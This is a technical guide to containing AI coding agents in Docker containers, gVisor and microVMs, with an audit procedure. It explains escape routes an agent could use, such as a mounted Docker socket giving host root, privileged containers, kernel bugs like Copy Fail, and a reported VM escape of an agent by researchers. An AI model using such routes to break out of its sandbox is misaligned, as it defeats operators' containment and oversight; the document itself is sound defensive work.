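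A custom seccomp profile could allow these calls without adding SYS_ADMIN, since bubblewrap can hold the capability in its own user namespace. But Docker's AppArmor profile also forbids mounting, and the kernel may refuse to mount a new copy of /proc while Docker masks parts of the existing one. An operator might have to loosen the seccomp profile, the AppArmor profile and the /proc masking to get the inner sandbox working fully.

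The host may also restrict user namespaces, as Ubuntu 24.04 does through AppArmor. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends loading an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap rather than lifting the restriction for every program on the machine.

Anthropic offers a weaker mode for containers without these privileges, but warns that it "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where something else provides isolation. A properly restricted container provides some isolation, so this mode can be a reasonable extra layer, but it doesn't justify loosening the container's restrictions.

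OpenAI lets operators either keep Codex's inner sandbox, if the container grants what bubblewrap needs, or turn it off and treat the container as the boundary. Turning it off requires no added privileges, but then nothing separates the commands the agent runs from the agent's own credentials. The operator should give such an agent only short-lived tokens that work for a single project.

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process restrict the files and TCP ports that it and its children may use. It needs no capability or namespace, though a process without SYS_ADMIN must turn on no-new-privileges first. Vaughan describes Landlock as the fallback that Codex can use when bubblewrap cannot create a user namespace.

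Landlock does not give a process a private view of the system, so other processes can remain visible to it, and Landlock alone cannot filter traffic by domain. *Sandlock* adds that filtering through a supervising program. It requires Linux 6.12 or later, and in Wang and Zheng's tests it took about 6 milliseconds to start a command, compared with about 300 milliseconds for rootless Docker. An operator who wants to run Sandlock inside a container should test it there, because Docker's system-call filter may block some of the calls the supervisor makes.

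With any of these options, it is worth checking that the inner sandbox is running. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. The `failIfUnavailable` setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case.

### Devices

Operators often use `--privileged` to give a container access to one device. Telepresence, a tool that connects a developer's computer to a Kubernetes cluster's network, needs a network tunnel device and NET_ADMIN. But its example for cloud development containers uses `--privileged`, which already grants NET_ADMIN, so the example's separate request for it is redundant.

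An agent container that runs a VPN client can be given the tunnel device through `--device` and the NET_ADMIN capability, which is a narrower grant than `--privileged`. Running the client in a helper container that shares its network namespace with the agent's container is better still, because the agent gets the connection without the capability.

Giving a container one named device grants much less than giving it all devices, but it still exposes the host's driver for that device. Programs control most devices through a general system call, `ioctl`, and often pass the details through a pointer. The seccomp filter cannot follow pointers, so it does little to limit what a process can make the driver do.

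- **Graphics cards.** Docker's `--gpus` option can name a particular NVIDIA card, and the container needs no added capability. The agent can reach NVIDIA's large driver in the host's kernel, and a bug there could compromise the host. If other jobs use the same card, the agent can also slow them down or possibly learn something about them. A card of its own is safer but costs more.
- **Hardware virtualisation.** An Android emulator or a microVM usually needs KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Access to the KVM device is enough, and `--group-add` can give an ordinary user permission to open it. This does not give the agent access to the host's memory or disks, but it exposes complicated kernel code. A software emulator needs no device and is much slower.
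- **User-space file systems.** Programs such as sshfs, which present remote or compressed data as ordinary files, need SYS_ADMIN as well as the FUSE device. The safer choice is to mount the files on the host and share that directory with the container. The agent then cannot mount anything else on its own, and it can read or change whatever the shared directory contains.

Giving a container access to a graphics card can also add more than a device file. Docker supports the Container Device Interface, a standard in which a file on the host describes what a container needs to use a device. Docker has enabled this by default since version 28.3.0. The file can add environment variables, host directories and programs that run as part of the container's setup. The Docker command may show only the device's name, so a reviewer should read that file too.

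Docker warns against giving untrusted containers a disk that may be removed. It doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that Linux may later assign the same device number to a different disk. `--device-cgroup-rule` rules that allow a whole range of devices have a similar problem, since they also cover devices that aren't connected yet.

### Docker inside the container

Coding agents often need to use containers themselves, for example to build an image, start a database for a test or run a multi-container application. These tasks normally go through a Docker daemon, and the options for supporting them differ mainly in where the daemon runs and with whose rights.

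Sometimes the agent needs only a running service. If tests require a PostgreSQL database, the operator can start one next to the agent's container and connect both to the same network. The agent then needs no access to Docker. However, somebody has to know in advance which services the project uses, and the agent cannot freely restart or reconfigure them.

#### A mounted Docker socket

The easiest way to make Docker commands work in a container is to mount the host's Docker socket inside it, so the commands go to the host's daemon. According to Docker's reference page, this gives the container "full access to create and manipulate the host's Docker daemon".

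Access to the Docker daemon amounts to root on the host even if the container has no capabilities, because the daemon carries out each request with its own privileges. The kernel checks the daemon's capabilities, not those of the process that sent the request.

An agent can run as an ordinary user with a capability mask of 0, the default seccomp profile and no-new-privileges, and still ask the Docker daemon for a second container that is privileged or shares the host's files. The first container's restrictions don't apply to the second. The agent needs only write permission on the Docker socket, which operators often grant through group membership.

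Mounting the Docker socket read-only protects the file, but a process can still connect to it and send requests. Cutting off the container's network does not block these requests either, because the socket is a file. A firewall in the agent's container does not cover containers that the agent starts through the socket, so the agent can use them to get around its network rules.

Reviewers should look for `--use-api-socket` as well as the Docker socket's path. This option mounts the socket and passes on the associated credentials, so the agent may also gain access to private image registries.

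An operator can put a filtering program between the agent and the Docker socket. Allowing only read requests is fairly easy, although descriptions of other containers may include passwords in their environment variables. Safely letting the agent create containers is much harder, because an ordinary creation request can include options that expose the host. The filter has to check for every such option, including ones that Docker adds later.

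Sandboxes for individual commands can also restrict Unix sockets, the type Docker uses. OpenAI's optional network proxy for Codex blocks any Unix socket the operator hasn't listed. Claude Code's sandbox needs an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets.

#### A privileged inner daemon

The other common method is to run a separate Docker daemon inside the agent's container. This daemon has to mount filesystems, create namespaces, manage control groups and configure networks, so people usually start the container with `--privileged`.

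An inner daemon has its own images and containers, so an agent that deletes them all by mistake leaves the host's untouched. This is an advantage over giving the agent the host's Docker socket. But an inner daemon offers hardly any protection against hostile code, because an agent that controls it can become root in the outer container, which is privileged.

Replacing `--privileged` with a list of capabilities helps little here. The list would have to include SYS_ADMIN, which is host-equivalent.

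A development container's configuration can also turn on privileged mode without containing the flag, because it can include ready-made features that enable it. The widely used Docker-in-Docker feature does this. The development container for containerd, the software Docker uses to manage containers, includes this feature along with a root user and the host's whole device directory. That access may suit people who develop a container runtime, but the configuration is a poor template for an agent.

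#### A rootless daemon

According to Wang and Zheng, running the Docker daemon as an ordinary user requires user namespaces and a configuration file that assigns extra user IDs to the account.

If a rootless Docker daemon runs on the host and the agent can access its socket, the agent gains the rights of the user who runs the daemon rather than root's. Running the daemon under a separate account that owns nothing else considerably reduces the damage the agent can do. The main remaining risks are kernel bugs and whatever the daemon can reach over the network.

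Running the rootless daemon inside the agent's container has limited benefit. Docker's ready-made image for this purpose starts the daemon as an ordinary user, but it still needs `--privileged` to turn off the seccomp filter, AppArmor and the masks over /proc, which removes most of the container's isolation layers.

#### The Sysbox runtime

Sysbox is a container runtime that an operator can select with Docker's `--runtime` flag in place of runc. It gives each container a user namespace and emulates some of the kernel files and operations that a Docker daemon expects. A daemon can then run inside the container without `--privileged`, and root in the container is an unprivileged user on the host.

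For an operator who has to stay with containers, Sysbox is a substantial improvement over a privileged inner daemon. However, someone must install and update it on every host. Its helper programs run as root there, so the operator has to trust them, and the container still shares the host's kernel.

#### Image builders without a daemon

An agent that only builds images may not need a Docker daemon. Kaniko builds an image inside an ordinary container by running each build step as root, and it needs capabilities similar to those for installing packages. Google has archived the original project, so an operator should check who maintains the version in use. Buildah and BuildKit's rootless mode are alternatives, but they normally create user namespaces, so they need filter changes like those for bubblewrap.

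These tools cannot replace Docker for tests that start several containers. A build also runs whatever its instructions contain, and an agent may have written them. The operator should run the builder in a separate container that has no secrets and can upload only to the registry location it needs. A separate builder adds a delay, and the agent loses some of Docker's local caching.

#### A daemon in its own virtual machine

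The remaining option is to give the agent a virtual machine with a Docker daemon inside. Docker Sandboxes, a product for coding agents, does this with a microVM. Arrange Act Assert, a software development blog, explains that the agent's Docker commands go to this private daemon and don't reach the host's containers or images unless the user deliberately shares something.

The agent can freely build images and start containers, including privileged ones, because the kernel they could take over belongs to the virtual machine. Some risks remain. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read, and that an agent can still change a project directory it has permission to write to. Docker therefore goes too far when it advises users to let agents in these sandboxes "run free" and argues that they cannot harm the user's computer.

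The virtual machine takes memory and disk space, and the agent may have to download images that the host already has. Docker says that its sandboxes pick up an agent's settings from the project but not its user-level settings from the host. Some cloud servers do not support nested virtual machines. Red Hat Developer (2025), for example, needed bare-metal servers to run privileged commands in small virtual machines on Kubernetes. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker now offers hosted microVMs for coding agents, which operators without suitable hardware can rent.

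| Option | What a hostile agent gains without a software bug | Can the agent start other containers? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted Docker socket | Root on the host | Yes | The host's security |
| Privileged inner daemon | Root on the host | Yes | The host's security |
| Rootless daemon on the host | The rights of the daemon's user | Yes | A separate account and some setup |
| Sysbox | Root in its own container | Yes | Extra trusted software on the host |
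| Builder without a daemon | Control of the build | No | Builds only |
| Daemon in a virtual machine | Root in the virtual machine | Yes | Memory, disk space and suitable hardware |

For an agent that needs to start containers, a Docker daemon in its own virtual machine is the best choice where the hardware allows it. Sysbox or a rootless daemon under a separate account is the next best choice. A mounted Docker socket or a privileged inner daemon is acceptable only if the host is itself a disposable virtual machine that contains nothing the agent should not reach.

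### Grants by task

The second column lists the most privilege that each task normally justifies adding to the agent's own container, starting from Docker's default filter and no capabilities.

| Task | Justified grant | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Debug the agent's own program | None | Start the program under the debugger |
| Debug a program in another container | SYS_PTRACE and that container's process-ID namespace | Run a copy of the program in the agent's container |
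| Find slow code | None, or a custom seccomp profile for hardware counters | The language's own profiler |
| Limit network access | None | A proxy or firewall outside the container |
| Use a VPN | The tunnel device and NET_ADMIN | A VPN client in a helper container |
| Run a browser | A custom seccomp profile that allows user namespaces | A browser in a separate container without secrets |
| Confine individual commands | None | Landlock, or the container as the only boundary |
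| Use a graphics card | One named card | A card that no other job uses |
| Run a virtual machine or emulator | The KVM device | A software emulator |
| Use a user-space file system | None | A mount on the host, shared as a directory |
| Use a database in tests | None | A service that the operator starts |
| Build images | None | A separate builder without secrets |
| Start other containers | None | A Docker daemon in its own virtual machine |

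## When to add a user namespace, a second kernel or a virtual machine

Running the Docker daemon in a virtual machine protects the host because the agent's containers then use a different kernel. This protection can also matter for an agent that needs no extra privilege. Without a virtual machine, its container may have an empty capability bounding set, the default seccomp profile and no access to the Docker socket, but its code still makes system calls to the host's kernel. A bug in the kernel code that handles one of those calls can be enough to take over the host.

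### A kernel bug that needed no capability

In April 2026, researchers disclosed a bug of this kind, CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail. It affects many Linux distributions released since 2017, according to *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The faulty code is in the kernel's cryptographic interface, which programs reach through AF_ALG sockets. Taeyang Lee of the company Theori found the bug with the help of an AI-based code scanner.

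The bug affects the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. An ordinary user could change four bytes in the cached copy of any file they could read. Programs that used the file then got the altered version. The kernel did not record the change and so never wrote it to disk, which meant that integrity checks could miss it.

All containers on a machine share one page cache. Docker explains that the altered pages are visible to the host and to every container that uses the same file, including files in shared image layers. The attacker needed only to create an AF_ALG socket, which requires no capability, so dropping Docker's 14 default capabilities would not have helped. The no-new-privileges option would have blocked one way of becoming root inside the container, but it would not have stopped the attacker from changing files that other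 workloads use.

Docker responded in version 29.4.2 by blocking AF_ALG sockets and the older `socketcall` in its default seccomp profile. Version 29.4.3 unblocked `socketcall` so that 32-bit programs would work again, although Docker's list of blocked calls still includes it. That version also added a rule covering both `socket` and `socketcall` to the default AppArmor profile, and a similar SELinux module that works only if the daemon runs with SELinux support turned on. On a host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux, a container can still get past the filter through `socketcall`. Docker calls patching the kernel "the real fix".

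A vulnerable kernel does not always lead to an escape. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes an attempt to exploit Copy Fail on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. The author became root inside a pod almost immediately but could not reach the host, and credits OpenShift's other security layers with preventing the escape. One failed attempt, published by the vendor, is only modest evidence that these layers would stop a more determined attacker. It is still a good reason to keep them, and the article lists four major Linux privilege-escalation bugs within about two weeks.

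Docker could block AF_ALG because few programs use it. Unix sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate, are much harder to do without. *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a Unix socket bug, CVE-2026-80521, that lets code leave a container and become root on the host. Kernel developers fixed it on 6 August 2026, but as of 23 September Ubuntu had not shipped the fix for three of its long-term releases, and the security company DepthFirst had published exploit code.

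### How many kernel vulnerabilities there are

CVE is the public catalogue of numbered, known vulnerabilities. In a 2026 post, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman counted 2,308 entries for Linux in the first half of the year (gregkh, 2026). By late September, DepthFirst's count for the year had reached 5,976, according to Cybernews. Entries can arrive in large batches. In a message on a security mailing list, Meissner (2026) quotes a count of 432 in about 31 hours in July.

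These totals are a poor measure of severity. Kroah-Hartman explains that kernel developers have to report every bug because they do not know how other people use their code, while many commercial vendors report only the bugs they consider serious. The Linux total is therefore not comparable with theirs. it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026) adds that AI tools now search parts of the kernel that people rarely reviewed, and that most of the new entries concern old, little-used drivers. A container without added devices cannot reach most of that code.

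DepthFirst concludes from the increase that containers are no longer a security boundary. The count does not prove this, and the company sells security products. The few bugs with working exploits, such as Copy Fail and CVE-2026-80521, are better evidence, because an agent's code needs only one reachable bug that the operator has not patched. Quick updates shorten the exposure, but Ubuntu users still had no update almost seven weeks after the kernel developers' fix.

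### User namespaces

A user namespace limits what root in the container can do with its capabilities. NET_ADMIN still works on the container's own network, but root can no longer load a kernel module with SYS_MODULE or mount a disk with SYS_ADMIN. Exploiting CVE-2026-72018 requires NET_ADMIN in the initial namespace, which root in the container no longer has.

A user namespace can also limit the damage from a bug in the software that starts containers. In November 2025, Docker released fixes for three runc bugs that allowed complete breakouts by bypassing runc's limits on writing to files under /proc. The sensitive files there belong to the host's root user, so if the namespace maps the container's root to a different host user, ordinary file permissions can still block the write.

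A user namespace does not protect against a bug like Copy Fail, which any ordinary user could exploit. The container's system calls still go to the host's kernel.

#### Remapping in Docker

Docker's `userns-remap` setting gives containers a user namespace while the daemon continues to run as root. Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* recommends running applications as an ordinary user first of all, and remapping for containers whose processes must be root. Setting it up involves these steps:

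1. Reserve a range of user and group IDs on the host that have no privileges there.
2. Turn on the setting in the daemon's configuration and restart the daemon.
3. Download or rebuild images and recreate containers. Docker keeps the remapped ones in a separate directory, so Docker advises using a new installation.
4. Change the ownership of shared directories where necessary. Files that belong to an unmapped user appear in the container to belong to nobody, and even root there cannot override their permissions.

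Docker refuses to combine user-namespace remapping with `--privileged` or with the host's process-ID or network namespace. An operator can exempt a container with `--userns=host`, but this removes the protection, so a reviewer should look for that option. All remapped containers use the same range of IDs, so an agent that escapes one may be able to read another's files.

Remapping user IDs has little effect on speed because the host kernel still handles each system call directly. The main drawback is having to correct file ownership.

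#### Rootless Docker

Under remapping, an agent that gains control of the Docker daemon gets root's rights on the host. Rootless Docker prevents this by running the daemon, as well as the containers, in a user namespace.

Networking works differently when Docker runs without root. Until version 29.5, according to Docker, a container configured to use the host's network received a network namespace inside Docker's own, and the host could not reach the container addresses that Docker displayed. Traffic may also pass through an extra program on its way to the host's network, which can slow large downloads. Docker without root still cannot store images on an NFS network drive.

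Rootless mode has traditionally not supported AppArmor profiles, so an operator who adopts it could lose the rule that covers both routes to an AF_ALG socket. This makes a patched kernel more important.

The start-up time of about 300 milliseconds that Wang and Zheng measured hardly matters if an agent works in one container for an hour. It matters more if the agent runs several dozen commands a minute and the operator creates a new container for each one.

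#### Enhanced Container Isolation

Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for personal computers, runs containers in a Linux virtual machine. It does not support `userns-remap` but offers Enhanced Container Isolation instead, which runs every container with Sysbox and gives each one a separate range of user IDs.

Docker, Sysbox's vendor, says Sysbox's techniques have minimal effect on what containers can do and how fast they run, but software that needs the host's namespaces or real hardware can still fail. All the containers also share the virtual machine's kernel, so a kernel bug may let one agent reach another's container and any folders the user has shared with the virtual machine.

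#### The kernel code that user namespaces expose

User namespaces can also make kernel bugs easier to reach, because an ordinary process that creates one gains capabilities inside it.

Gayathri G (2026) describes a 13-year-old bug in Open vSwitch, a part of the kernel that connects virtual networks, in *CVE-2026-64531*. An ordinary user could exploit it to become root without NET_ADMIN on the host. The attacker would probably create a user namespace and use NET_ADMIN there, since networking code often accepts the capability from within one.

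It is therefore safer for Docker to create the namespace and for its default seccomp profile to stop the agent from creating more. The operator should still drop unneeded capabilities inside the namespace. NET_ADMIN, for example, has less power there but still lets the agent reach the same networking code in the host's kernel.

### A second kernel in user space: gVisor

gVisor, a project from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. Most of it is an ordinary program called the Sentry, which reimplements a large part of Linux. An operator installs gVisor's runtime, `runsc`, and selects it with Docker's `--runtime` option. When a program in the container opens a file, the following happens:

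1. The program makes the usual Linux system call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out.
3. The Sentry checks file permissions and capabilities against its own records.
4. If the Sentry needs something from the host, such as data from a shared directory, it requests that through a smaller set of system calls, which its own seccomp filter limits.

Capabilities in the container therefore apply to the Sentry's version of Linux. NET_ADMIN normally changes routes in the Sentry's network code, and SYS_MODULE cannot load a module into the host kernel. An agent running as root in such a container poses far less risk to the host than one running as root in an ordinary container.

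The host's kernel still supplies memory and processor time, carries network traffic and stores files. An attacker may still be able to reach a bug in one of these functions if the Sentry passes on the right kind of request. With Copy Fail, for example, a request for an AF_ALG socket goes to the Sentry and would reach the faulty code only if the Sentry opened such a socket on the host. An attacker could also look for a bug in the Sentry itself and then try to break out through the calls its filter permits.

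gVisor's main disadvantage is limited compatibility. Programs that use uncommon system calls, special devices or detailed files under /proc may fail, and so may some debuggers and profilers. Running Docker inside gVisor needs extra configuration. Graphics cards work only if gVisor specifically supports their driver, and it still passes some requests to the real driver.

gVisor does not have to start a full guest operating system, so its start-up time is usually closer to a container's than to a conventional virtual machine's. Its effect on running speed depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Long calculations run at nearly normal speed, but unpacking thousands of small files, searching a large source tree or installing JavaScript packages can be much slower. Coding agents do these things constantly, so a benchmark of pure computation would mislead an operator. A clean build and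 the full test suite, run once with runc and once with `runsc`, give a more useful comparison.

### MicroVMs

A microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features separate its memory from that of the machine that runs it. Here, "outer machine" means the machine that runs a virtual machine, because the host of a container inside a virtual machine is the virtual machine itself.

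Amazon developed Firecracker, a program that creates microVMs with only a few virtual devices. Kata Containers uses Firecracker or a similar program to run containers in small virtual machines, and operators can keep their usual container tools. Docker Sandboxes is a finished product that runs coding agents in microVMs.

Inside a microVM, a capability grants all its usual Linux privileges, but only over the guest kernel. SYS_MODULE lets a process load a kernel module and SYS_ADMIN lets it mount a disk, but both actions affect the virtual machine. A microVM is therefore the most suitable boundary for tools that need real privilege.

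| | User namespace | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS_ADMIN | Mounts some virtual filesystems in the container | Changes mounts in the Sentry | Mounts the guest's disks |
| SYS_MODULE | Has no effect | Has no effect | Loads code into the guest kernel |
| NET_ADMIN | Changes the container's network | Changes the Sentry's network | Changes the guest's network |
| Kernel that handles the agent's ordinary system calls | The host's | The Sentry | The guest's |
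| A bug like Copy Fail | Affects the host | Affects the host only if the Sentry passes on the call | Affects the guest |

CERT/CC confirms the last entry for Copy Fail. The guest kernel in a microVM is also vulnerable, but an attacker cannot use the bug directly to escape the microVM, and its effects stay within that virtual machine. Operators still have to update the guest kernel, particularly if a microVM runs more than one container.

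The agent can still reach some code on the outer machine: KVM or another hypervisor, the program that emulates the virtual devices, and any service that shares folders or forwards network traffic. A security engineer quoted by Cybernews argues that this code is a smaller target than the Linux kernel, so an escape is less likely. Each added device or shared folder makes the target larger.

MicroVMs need hardware virtualisation, which many rented servers do not offer. Graphics cards and other hardware are harder to connect, and builds can be slow in a folder shared from the host. Copying the project into the guest often fixes the slow builds, but somebody then has to copy the results back.

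Amazon designed Firecracker to start a minimal guest in about 125 milliseconds. An agent will usually wait longer, because the guest may also have to start a Docker daemon and load the agent's tools. Starting from a saved snapshot of a prepared guest shortens the wait, but the snapshot should contain no tokens or files from an earlier task. Once the microVM is running, computation is close to normal speed, but disk and network access slow down more because they pass through virtual devices. Each guest reserves memory for its own kernel and services, which may limit how many agents fit on a server.

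#### A credential flaw without an escape

Docker Sandboxes keeps credentials out of the microVM. When the agent contacts a service such as GitHub, a proxy on the host adds the credential to the request, so the agent can use the account without reading the credential.

In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in this arrangement, CVE-2026-136998. According to the technology magazine PCQuest, a modified third-party agent kit (an add-on that configures an agent) could make Docker Sandboxes disclose credentials to destinations the user had not approved. The flaw affected integrations with 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs demonstrated the flaw with a test credential, and the published findings include no confirmation of widespread exploitation.

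The attacker did not have to escape the microVM, because the proxy outside it held the credentials. Version 0.55.0 fixes the flaw. Operators can limit the damage from similar flaws by using keys that work for only one project, expire soon and have a spending limit.

### Privileged containers in a disposable virtual machine

Some operators argue that `--privileged` is acceptable inside a virtual machine that they delete after each task. If the agent takes over the host, it controls a machine that contains nothing of value and will soon be deleted. The operator also doesn't have to find out which permissions each tool needs.

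The argument holds if the virtual machine runs one agent for one task, has no access to valuable files or accounts, and gets its network rules from outside. The operator must also delete its disk afterwards and review the agent's output before using it elsewhere. Many setups that people call disposable do not meet all these conditions.

A user may share a whole home directory with the virtual machine but mount only one project from it in the container. In an ordinary container, the mount namespace hides the rest of the directory. Root in a privileged container can bypass that namespace and reach everything the user shared with the virtual machine.

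SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a Linux virtual machine and into the Mac that ran it. They used a Linux privilege-escalation bug, which can give root in the guest but does not by itself give access to the Mac. The researchers' advice to restrict folder access suggests that the escape relied at least partly on shared files.

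A read-only share is safer if the outer machine enforces it. Docker's release notes for version 29.10.1, from November 2026, list a bug that let a process in a container make a read-only directory writable while someone copied files into the container. The copy operation could then change the host directory.

**Credentials.** Deleting a virtual machine does not cancel a token that the agent has already sent elsewhere. Cloud servers often have their own account, and programs on them can request temporary keys for it from the provider. If that account can read a company's storage or create other servers, the virtual machine is valuable to an attacker even when its disk is empty.

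**Network access.** A process with root in the virtual machine can remove firewall rules set there. An agent on a company network may also be able to reach internal services that trust any machine on it. So the provider's firewall or the machine running the virtual machine has to enforce network limits.

**Several agents.** A privileged agent can read the files and tokens of every other container in the same virtual machine. Giving each agent its own container does not prevent this, because any privileged agent can take over the host that the containers share.

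Even when these conditions hold, `--privileged` removes a useful barrier, because an attacker in the container no longer needs the kernel bug they would normally need to become root in the guest. The attacker still needs a way to reach the outer machine, but virtual machine boundaries do occasionally fail. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, a KVM bug from November 2026 let root in a guest read and write the outer machine's memory on some AMD servers.

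Docker's default seccomp profile is also useful inside a virtual machine because it blocks AF_VSOCK, a type of socket for communication between the virtual machine and its host. `--privileged` turns the profile off, so the agent can try to contact any services on the host that listen on these sockets.

Even inside a virtual machine, an ordinary container with no added capabilities is therefore still the better choice for tasks that need no privilege. If a tool such as a nested Docker daemon needs `--privileged`, a disposable virtual machine that meets the conditions is suitable for running it.

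### Choosing a boundary

The choice depends on how far the operator trusts the code, what an escape would expose and how much privilege the task needs. Trusting the model isn't enough to make the code it runs trustworthy, because an agent may install an unknown package or follow instructions planted in a web page.

| Trust in the code | Value of the host | Privilege needed | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
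| Reviewed code and known packages | Low, with one agent | None | An ordinary container with no capabilities |
| Reviewed code and known packages | High | Root, to install packages | A container with a user namespace |
| Unreviewed code | Low, with one agent | None | An ordinary container with no capabilities, on a patched kernel |
| Unreviewed code | High | None, or root inside the container | gVisor if the tools work in it, otherwise a microVM |
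| Unreviewed code | Any | A host-equivalent capability or a Docker daemon | A microVM for each agent |
| Code that is probably hostile | High | Any | A virtual machine on separate hardware, with no valuable credentials |

A developer's laptop is usually a high-value host, and so is a server that runs agents for several customers. A rented virtual machine may be low-value if its account has almost no other permissions.

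An operator who cannot use gVisor or a microVM can make an ordinary container safer by adding a user namespace and updating the kernel promptly. But if the agent runs unreviewed code on a valuable host, moving it to a separate, inexpensive machine is safer than adding another layer of isolation on the same kernel.

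## Checking and enforcing a container's privileges

An operator can choose a sensible boundary and still run a weak container, because many of the options passed to Docker come from a tool's published configuration. In June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues recorded the extra privileges in eight containerised security-testing agents. In the table below, the orchestrating container is the one that runs the agent's loop and sends commands to the others.

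| Extra privilege | Tools that grant it | Of these, only to the orchestrating container |
|---|---|---|
| NET_ADMIN | 7 | 0 |
| NET_RAW | 5 | 0 |
| The host's network | 3 | 0 |
| The Docker socket | 3 | 2 |
| A directory of settings or credentials from the host | 3 | 1 |
| `--privileged` | 2 | 1 |
| Seccomp filter explicitly off | 2 | 0 |
| SYS_ADMIN | 1 | 0 |
| SYS_PTRACE | 1 | 0 |
| AppArmor explicitly off | 1 | 0 |

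Some of these grants have a technical reason, since many security-testing programs build their own network packets or inspect memory. Others look like leftovers. For example, the tool PentestAgent uses `--privileged` and also adds NET_ADMIN and SYS_ADMIN, which the flag already grants. Another tool, PentAGI, adds no capabilities to any container but gives its orchestrating container access to the Docker socket.

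The researchers reached the host in ten of the twelve tools they tested. STRIX, which adds both network capabilities, was not among the ten.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary coding agents, which rarely need low-level network access and may come with fewer privileges. They also can't show how dangerous any one capability is, because most of the tools combine several risky settings and some of the weaknesses were in the programs that control the containers. The researchers report that they found no reliable way out of STRIX's container, but this doesn't prove that NET_ADMIN is safe. They work for Cracken, which sells its own security-testing product, but the configurations are public, so anyone can check them.

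### The review in order

A reviewer should compare the privileges the operator requested with those the kernel enforces, because they can differ. Starting with the launch configuration saves time, since a reviewer who finds `--privileged` there can already answer several of the later questions.

1. Read the launch configuration. Find every file and script that contributes options, and read the combined result. Each added capability, device and security option needs a reason, and so does running as root.
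2. Inspect the running container. The `docker inspect` command prints the settings Docker used, which may be older than the configuration file if somebody edited the file after the container was created. The audit that Datadog describes uses this command to read the privileged setting of every container, including stopped ones. The list of added capabilities can be empty for a privileged container, so the reviewer needs both values.
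3. Read the capability masks. The kernel reports the bounding and effective sets of each process, in the hexadecimal form explained earlier. It is safer to read them from the host, because root in the container could replace the program that displays them.
4. Check the seccomp filter and the security module. In the same kernel report, a seccomp value of 0 means that the process has no filter and 2 means that it has one. The number does not identify the profile, so the reviewer also has to look at the container's security options and the Docker daemon's default.
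5. List the devices. This includes rules that allow a whole range of devices, requests for graphics cards, and any Container Device Interface file behind a device name.
6. List the mounts. For each host directory, the reviewer should ask what it contains, whether the agent can write to it, and whether any file in it controls how a container or another program starts.
7. Look for shared namespaces. The container may share the process-ID, network or message-queue namespace of the host or of another container. On a daemon that remaps user IDs, it may also have an exemption from the remapping.
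8. Look for access to a Docker daemon, which can amount to root on the host. In Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them*, the check searches the list of mounts for the socket's file name. This misses a mount of the directory that contains the socket. A daemon may also accept requests over the network, so the reviewer should check for that too.

Two Docker bugs show why the fourth step should cover the running container. Before version 29.4.0, privileged containers could lose their operator-specified AppArmor profile when they restarted, according to release notes from Docker (2026). Anyone who checked only the launch configuration would have thought the profile was still active. Before version 29.4.3, restarting the daemon after an update also failed to load the new default AppArmor profile, so the old one stayed in force until someone rebooted the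 machine.

Two hosts can start a container from identical files and protect it differently, because each host's daemon has its own defaults, which do not appear among the container's options. In the daemon's configuration, an operator can set a different seccomp profile for all containers or turn the filter off. Since version 29.8.0, the operator can do the same for the template of the default AppArmor profile.

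### An invented audit

Suppose that a team runs a coding agent as root in a Docker container, without a user namespace. The container has its own process-ID and network namespaces, no added devices, and these settings:

| Setting | The team's reason | Does the capability mask change? | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS_ADMIN added | The tests mount temporary storage | Yes | The `--tmpfs` option |
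| Seccomp filter off | The browser's sandbox would not start | No | A browser in a separate container |
| Docker socket mounted | The tests start a database | No | A database that the operator starts |
| Project directory shared | The agent edits the code | No | Keep it |

A check for `--privileged` passes because nobody used the flag. The container's bounding and effective masks are both a82425fb, while a default container has a80425fb. The masks differ by one digit, and the kernel prints each with eight leading zeros, so a reviewer comparing them by eye could easily miss a host-equivalent capability. It is better to have a program compare the mask with an expected value.

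The reviewer can't detect the other two problems from the mask. The missing filter shows up in the fourth step, where the seccomp value is 0, and the socket shows up in the sixth step, among the mounts.

If the team responds by removing only SYS_ADMIN, the mask goes back to a80425fb, the same as a default container's. A monitoring program that compared only masks would then accept this container. But the agent's code could still get root on the host through the Docker socket, without exploiting a software bug, and could still make system calls that Docker normally blocks, such as those for io_uring.

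Once the team has made all three changes and dropped every capability, the mask is 0, the seccomp value is 2, and the project directory is the only host directory in the container. The team should then rerun the tests, because any that relied on root's ability to ignore file permissions may now fail.

### Where privilege enters unnoticed

#### Compose files

Docker Compose starts one or more containers from a settings file. The file can set almost every option discussed so far, including privileged mode, added capabilities, devices, host namespaces and mounts, so a reviewer who searches scripts for `--privileged` will miss privileged mode set in this file.

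Compose can also combine several files. By default, it applies any override file it finds next to the main one and merges their lists of capabilities. A developer may create an override file to get a debugger working and forget about it. If the files are in the project directory, the agent may be able to write one itself. The reviewer should read the combined settings, which `docker compose config` prints.

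#### Development-container settings

A development container can get privileges from its image, as well as from its settings file and the ready-made features described earlier. Image builders can store development-container settings in an image's metadata, and the editor merges them with the project's own. If any source enables privileged mode, the container is privileged, and it gets every capability that any source adds. The container can therefore be privileged even when the project's settings file looks harmless, and a new version of the base image can change the container's privileges without any edit to the project. For these containers, the second step of the review is more reliable than the first.

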